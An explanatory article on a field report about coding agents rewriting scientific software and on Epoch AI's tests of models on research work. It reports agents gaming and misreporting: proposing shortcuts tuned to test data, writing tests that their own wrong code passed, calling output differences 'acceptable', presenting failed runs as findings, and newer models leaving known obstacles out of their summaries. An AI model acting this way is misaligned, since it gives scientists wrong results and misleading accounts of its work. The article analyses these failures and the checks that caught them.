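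The report is weak evidence about how often such projects succeed. Li and colleagues collected the accounts after the work was done, without a common protocol, and people whose projects had failed had less reason to contribute. The contributors supplied their own figures, and nobody reran all the benchmarks. OpenAI sells coding agents, and its staff wrote or co-wrote three of the eight accounts, although some of the other groups used Anthropic's agent. Claims about time saved are based mostly on the contributors' impressions. The report is more useful for learning how agents fail, because the contributors describe their agents' mistakes in detail and had little reason to exaggerate them.

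### A project the agent did almost alone

Andrew Ho of OpenAI used one prompt to ask GPT-5.2 to find, make and benchmark speed improvements to HI.SIM. The agent built its own test cases and compared the new program's output with the old one's. Its edits were small, such as removing repeated divisions and writing results to disk in larger batches. They cut the running time by 23.72%, and a second round with GPT-5.6 cut the remaining time by 9.5%.

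The agent needed so little help because any edit that changed even one character of the output failed the test, so nobody had to set a tolerance or judge whether a difference mattered. The edits were also mostly independent, so the agent could test each one separately and discard it if it didn't help. But identical output shows only that the new simulator behaves like the old one on the cases tested, including any unrealistic sequencing errors the old one made.

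In the hifiasm project, where the goal was speed and the test was less strict, the agent's first proposals included doing fewer rounds of error correction and fixing the size of data structures to suit the small test dataset. Suyash Shringarpure, also of OpenAI, added instructions against such shortcuts and gave the model measurements of where the program spent its time. He also rejected any version that changed the order of the DNA fragments in a simulated genome. On real human data, the best version produced almost the same assembly as the original program, with 43 differences among 10.77 million overlaps between fragments.

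### The bayesm rewrite

Economists and marketing researchers use bayesm to estimate, for example, how much customers value each feature of a camera. Andrew Bai (University of Chicago) and Ho asked GPT-5.2 to rewrite bayesm in Rust, then mostly typed "continue" until the model reported that it had finished. Guiding the model took less than five hours of an engineer's time.

Many of bayesm's programs are samplers, whose draws are random, so two correct versions won't give identical results. Bai and Ho therefore compared averages. For each population average, they calculated the gap

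$$g = \frac{|m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}}|}{s_{\text{old}}}$$

where $m_{\text{new}}$ and $m_{\text{old}}$ are the two programs' estimates and $s_{\text{old}}$ is the standard deviation of the original program's posterior. A gap above 0.25 counted as a failure.

The main test used data from 332 people who had each chosen between cameras 16 times. The rewrite made 100,000 draws in 63.3 seconds, compared with 146.4 seconds for the original, a 2.31-fold speedup. With 200,000 draws and eight processor threads, it was 9.51 times faster.

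All these runs met the agreement threshold, though one only narrowly. On a single thread, the largest gap was 0.177 with 100,000 draws and 0.237 with 200,000, although random differences normally shrink with more draws. The gaps on eight threads were below 0.05, so the larger ones may be due to chance.

### A sampler that used the reciprocal of the variance

Bai and Ho then had agents add Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that uses the slope of the posterior to determine where to move next, and NUTS, a version of HMC that sets the length of each move automatically. Both need an estimate of how widely each parameter's plausible values spread, so that they can take large steps where the spread is wide and small steps where it is narrow.

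The program should have stored each parameter's variance, $s^2$, but it stored $1/s^2$. In the standard form of HMC, the size of a step is proportional to the square root of the stored value, so the error makes it proportional to $1/s$ instead of $s$.

If every parameter has a spread of 0.5, the correct steps are 0.5 and the faulty ones are 2, four times too large. But the sampler also tunes one overall step size, and dividing that by four corrects every step.

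If one parameter has a spread of 1 and another has a spread of 9, the correct steps are 1 and 9, but the faulty ones are 1 and 1/9. No single factor can correct both, because a factor that gives the narrow parameter the right step leaves the wide one's step 81 times too small.

The faulty sampler passed the first tests, which used a model of customer choices whose parameters all had a similar spread. When the model had eight coefficients, NUTS did 1.45 times as much useful sampling per second as the standard method. The next model had one parameter whose spread was about nine times wider than the others', and that parameter barely moved during the run.

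Standard convergence checks caught the problem. One estimates the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that a correlated sequence is equivalent to. The team required at least 400, but NUTS reached only 224 for the wide parameter. In the HMC runs, the narrow parameters jumped from one side of the posterior to the other on successive draws, so the formula gave an effective sample size about 3.6 times the number of draws the program had made.

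A sampler with badly scaled steps still reaches the right posterior if it runs long enough. The main danger was that someone would trust a run that was much too short.

### Two faults that comparing averages could miss

NUTS also had a fault in how it constructed each move, and this one biased the results. Comparing averages didn't reveal the bias because it affected a covariance parameter, which describes how customers' preferences vary. A program can correctly estimate how much the average customer would pay for a better zoom lens but still misjudge how much customers differ. Simulation-based calibration, which checks how true values rank among a sampler's draws, revealed the bias.

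The other extension was a rewrite of bayesm.HART, which uses decision trees to predict customers' preferences from their characteristics. To stop the trees from fitting noise, the original program pulls their effects towards zero by an amount that adapts to the estimated scale of each coefficient. The agents replaced this adaptive amount with a single constant for all coefficients.

The rewrite's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's. But correlation doesn't depend on scale, so predictions half as large as the original's would have a correlation of 1. When Bai and Ho compared the coefficients separately, 11 of the 14 averages differed by more than 0.25 standard deviations, and one differed by 1.2. Changing the constant didn't solve the problem, because no single value suited every coefficient.

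Simulation-based calibration alone could have missed this fault, because a fixed amount of shrinkage is a different prior, and a sampler that applied that prior correctly would pass. The original program was needed to show that it was the wrong prior.

| Fault | Test that missed it | Test that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal of the variance | Averages and convergence on parameters of similar spread | Convergence with one much wider parameter |
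| Faulty construction of moves | Averages | Simulation-based calibration |
| Fixed shrinkage | Overall correlation of predictions | Comparing each coefficient with the original |

After the repairs, the samplers passed their convergence checks and simulation-based calibration. The HART rewrite, which had been 3.6 times slower than the original because of a separate inefficiency, became 2.6 times faster. There is less evidence that its shrinkage is now correct. Bai and Ho show that changing the old constant no longer affects the result, so the code no longer uses it, but they don't report how many of the 11 coefficients that had disagreed still do.

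### Following one read through two programs

STAR is a widely used program that finds where short pieces of RNA sequence, called reads, belong in a genome. It seems to be no longer maintained. James Ferguson of the Garvan Institute and others rewrote it as rustar-aligner using Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

The agent stalled when about 90% of the results matched. The remaining bugs overlapped, so fixing one often lowered overall agreement, and the agent then undid the fix. For example, suppose one bug adds 1 to a read's score and another subtracts 1. The score is right by accident, and correcting either bug alone makes it wrong.

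The team solved this by letting the agent add diagnostic output to both STAR and the new program. The agent could then follow a single read through both programs and find the first step where they differed. The team also allowed agreement to fall temporarily while the agent worked through the bugs. One bug was a "greater than or equal to" sign where STAR had "greater than", which matters only when the two values are equal.

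Carlini used GCC in a similar way when sixteen agents were stuck on the Linux kernel. In both projects, the trusted program became much more useful once it could locate the fault rather than only detect it.

The final agreement was 99.815% for single reads and 99.883% for paired reads, excluding cases where STAR chooses at random between equally good positions. This test used only 10,000 yeast reads. At the paired-read rate, a human dataset of 186 million reads, the size used to test RustQC, would contain about 218,000 disagreements. The rate for human data could differ, and the effect on a study would depend on whether the disagreements were spread evenly or concentrated in a few genes.

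The comparison also covered only some of the output. When the team ran rustar-aligner inside a complete analysis pipeline, they found that it added 33 to the quality scores, which doubled the reported average quality. It also left out information that a later program needed to estimate gene activity.

### Explained-away differences and a faulty test

RustQC replaces 15 tools that each read the same large file separately. Philip Ewels, of the software company Seqera, had agents write the first version in days, but matching the original tools took another month. Most of the program's faults were small differences in numbers or formatting, and it rarely crashed. The agent usually noticed the differences but called them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable".

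Some differences between correct programs are acceptable, as with the nine seismic packages that Hatton compared. But Ewels didn't let the agent decide which differences were acceptable. An automated test ran the old and new tools on the same data and reported any difference in a value, column, heading or file name. Ewels relied on this test instead of reviewing the code line by line. The test needed large, real datasets because many faults didn't appear on small ones.

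Ferguson built svb, a data-compression library, with an agent. The agent repeatedly wrote simplified methods that were wrong, along with tests that those methods passed. Ferguson had to read the code after each round of changes to catch the mistakes.

HelixForge had a different problem, because its reference was flawed. The established tool, BamSurgeon, inserts mutations at known positions in real DNA data so that researchers can test programs that detect mutations. But it leaves a recognisable pattern in nearly all the reads it edits, about 1,971 per run. Matching its output exactly would have reproduced that pattern, so the HelixForge team, from the company MinosAI, instead checked whether the mutations they had requested appeared in the data at the right frequency. HelixForge left the pattern in an average of 0.4 reads per run, though the comparison used only one person's DNA and a small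 part of one chromosome.

The team's checks were not always right either. One check, meant to detect an unnatural balance between reads from DNA's two strands, raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the data. The agent responded by changing the GPU code, which was not the cause. When a test fails, either the program or the test could be wrong, so somebody still has to find out which.

### How much did an exact reference matter?

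The agents worked most independently on HI.SIM, where the output had to match exactly, and on the basic bayesm port, where each new function could be checked against the original. In every project except HI.SIM, people put most of their effort into defining what was correct, building tests and investigating differences. Li and colleagues compare this role to a product manager's.

Having an existing program to copy was not enough for agents to work autonomously. rustar-aligner needed constant guidance even though STAR was a complete reference. This may be because STAR's parts depend closely on one another, while the HI.SIM edits were small and separate. Ho also worked on both of the most autonomous projects, so some of the difference may come from how Ho works. Eight projects are too few to separate these explanations.

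Other first-hand accounts fit the same pattern. Mishra-Sharma's agent worked alone for days with CLASS as its reference. Nguyen's agent also had a reference, but a physicist still had to point out that it was treating the blurring incorrectly. Checking a result against a reference can reveal an error without identifying the scientific assumption that caused it.

### Rules against silent fallbacks

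Some practitioners have turned such experiences into instructions for their agents. In Fred Hutch's *Writing scientific code using agents*, from November 2025, the computational biologist Erick Matsen starts by arguing that although a web server should keep running when it receives bad input, a scientific analysis should stop at once, because it may otherwise produce a wrong result that nobody notices.

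Matsen observes that coding agents tend to write the first kind of program, filling gaps with default values. In the coating experiment, for instance, an agent might write the first of these two lines:

```python
baseline = readings.get("baseline", 20.0)
baseline = readings["baseline"]
```

If the baseline temperature is missing, the first line uses 20 °C and continues, while the second stops with an error. If the true baseline was 25 °C, the first line would overstate the bracket's temperature rise by 5 °C, which is more than the 3 °C effect the manufacturer cares about.

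Matsen's standing instructions therefore forbid silent fallbacks. For example, a program that can't find the model it needs must stop and name the missing model instead of using the first one available. The RustQC and HelixForge teams adopted similar rules. HelixForge at first mishandled overlapping insertions and deletions, producing plausible but incorrect genomes, so the team made it stop whenever it couldn't make an edit safely.

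Matsen also recommends several ways to create a reference where none exists:

- Write a slow version of a calculation that is simple enough to be obviously correct, and compare the fast version with it.
- Process a small part of the data with separate, readable code, check that code carefully, and make sure the full pipeline gives the same results.
- Read the papers that describe the data, find facts such as the expected number of sequences, and have the program check them.
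- Have an agent translate the code back into mathematical notation, which is easier for a person to review.

These are one group's working rules, and Matsen reports no experiment measuring how many errors they prevent. The slow version can contain the same mistakes as the fast one, such as a wrong equation, whereas the facts from papers come from outside the code.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own research

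The field report's contributors chose their own projects and graded their own results. Epoch AI also graded models on its own work, but it gave several models the same tasks and judged their output by the standard it expects of employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round tested six models on 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

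In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Even so, Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to design experiments that somebody could carry out.

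One failure closely resembles the silent errors in scientific code. GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a small experiment on other models, but it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. The code ran as written, but the agent misinterpreted the results and presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

In November, Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of the same two. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

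These tests cover AI research, not simulations or laboratory data, and another organisation might set a different standard. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the average score down, so the scores understate progress.

### What have newer models changed?

The clearest change is that some projects have become possible. In early 2025, Sergey Feldman of the Allen Institute for AI tried to move MHCflurry to its new machine-learning library using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After a week and about 200 saved changes, one component worked, and Feldman gave up. Between January and March 2026, Claude Code and Codex completed the migration, taking turns writing and reviewing code. Feldman thinks the main obstacle had been the models, not the software around them, and that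 the job was "practically impossible until Opus 4.5". Ewels's attempts at a rewrite like RustQC had also failed in 2025.

Even the successful MHCflurry agents introduced many subtle errors, such as different default settings in the two libraries. People had to keep questioning the results. Most of the projects used models that are now several versions old. Bai and Ho expect that GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed much less guidance with bayesm than GPT-5.2 did, but they didn't repeat the project to check.

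Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for such a repeat. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* lists scores of 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific tasks, but the two models tied on Epoch's tasks.

Some evidence also suggests that newer models are not always better at reporting problems. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, though they performed similarly on most other alignment tests. A scientist who relies on the agent's summary could therefore get less warning from a newer model. Ewels's method would be less affected, because it compares the programs' outputs and doesn't rely on the agent's opinion of them.
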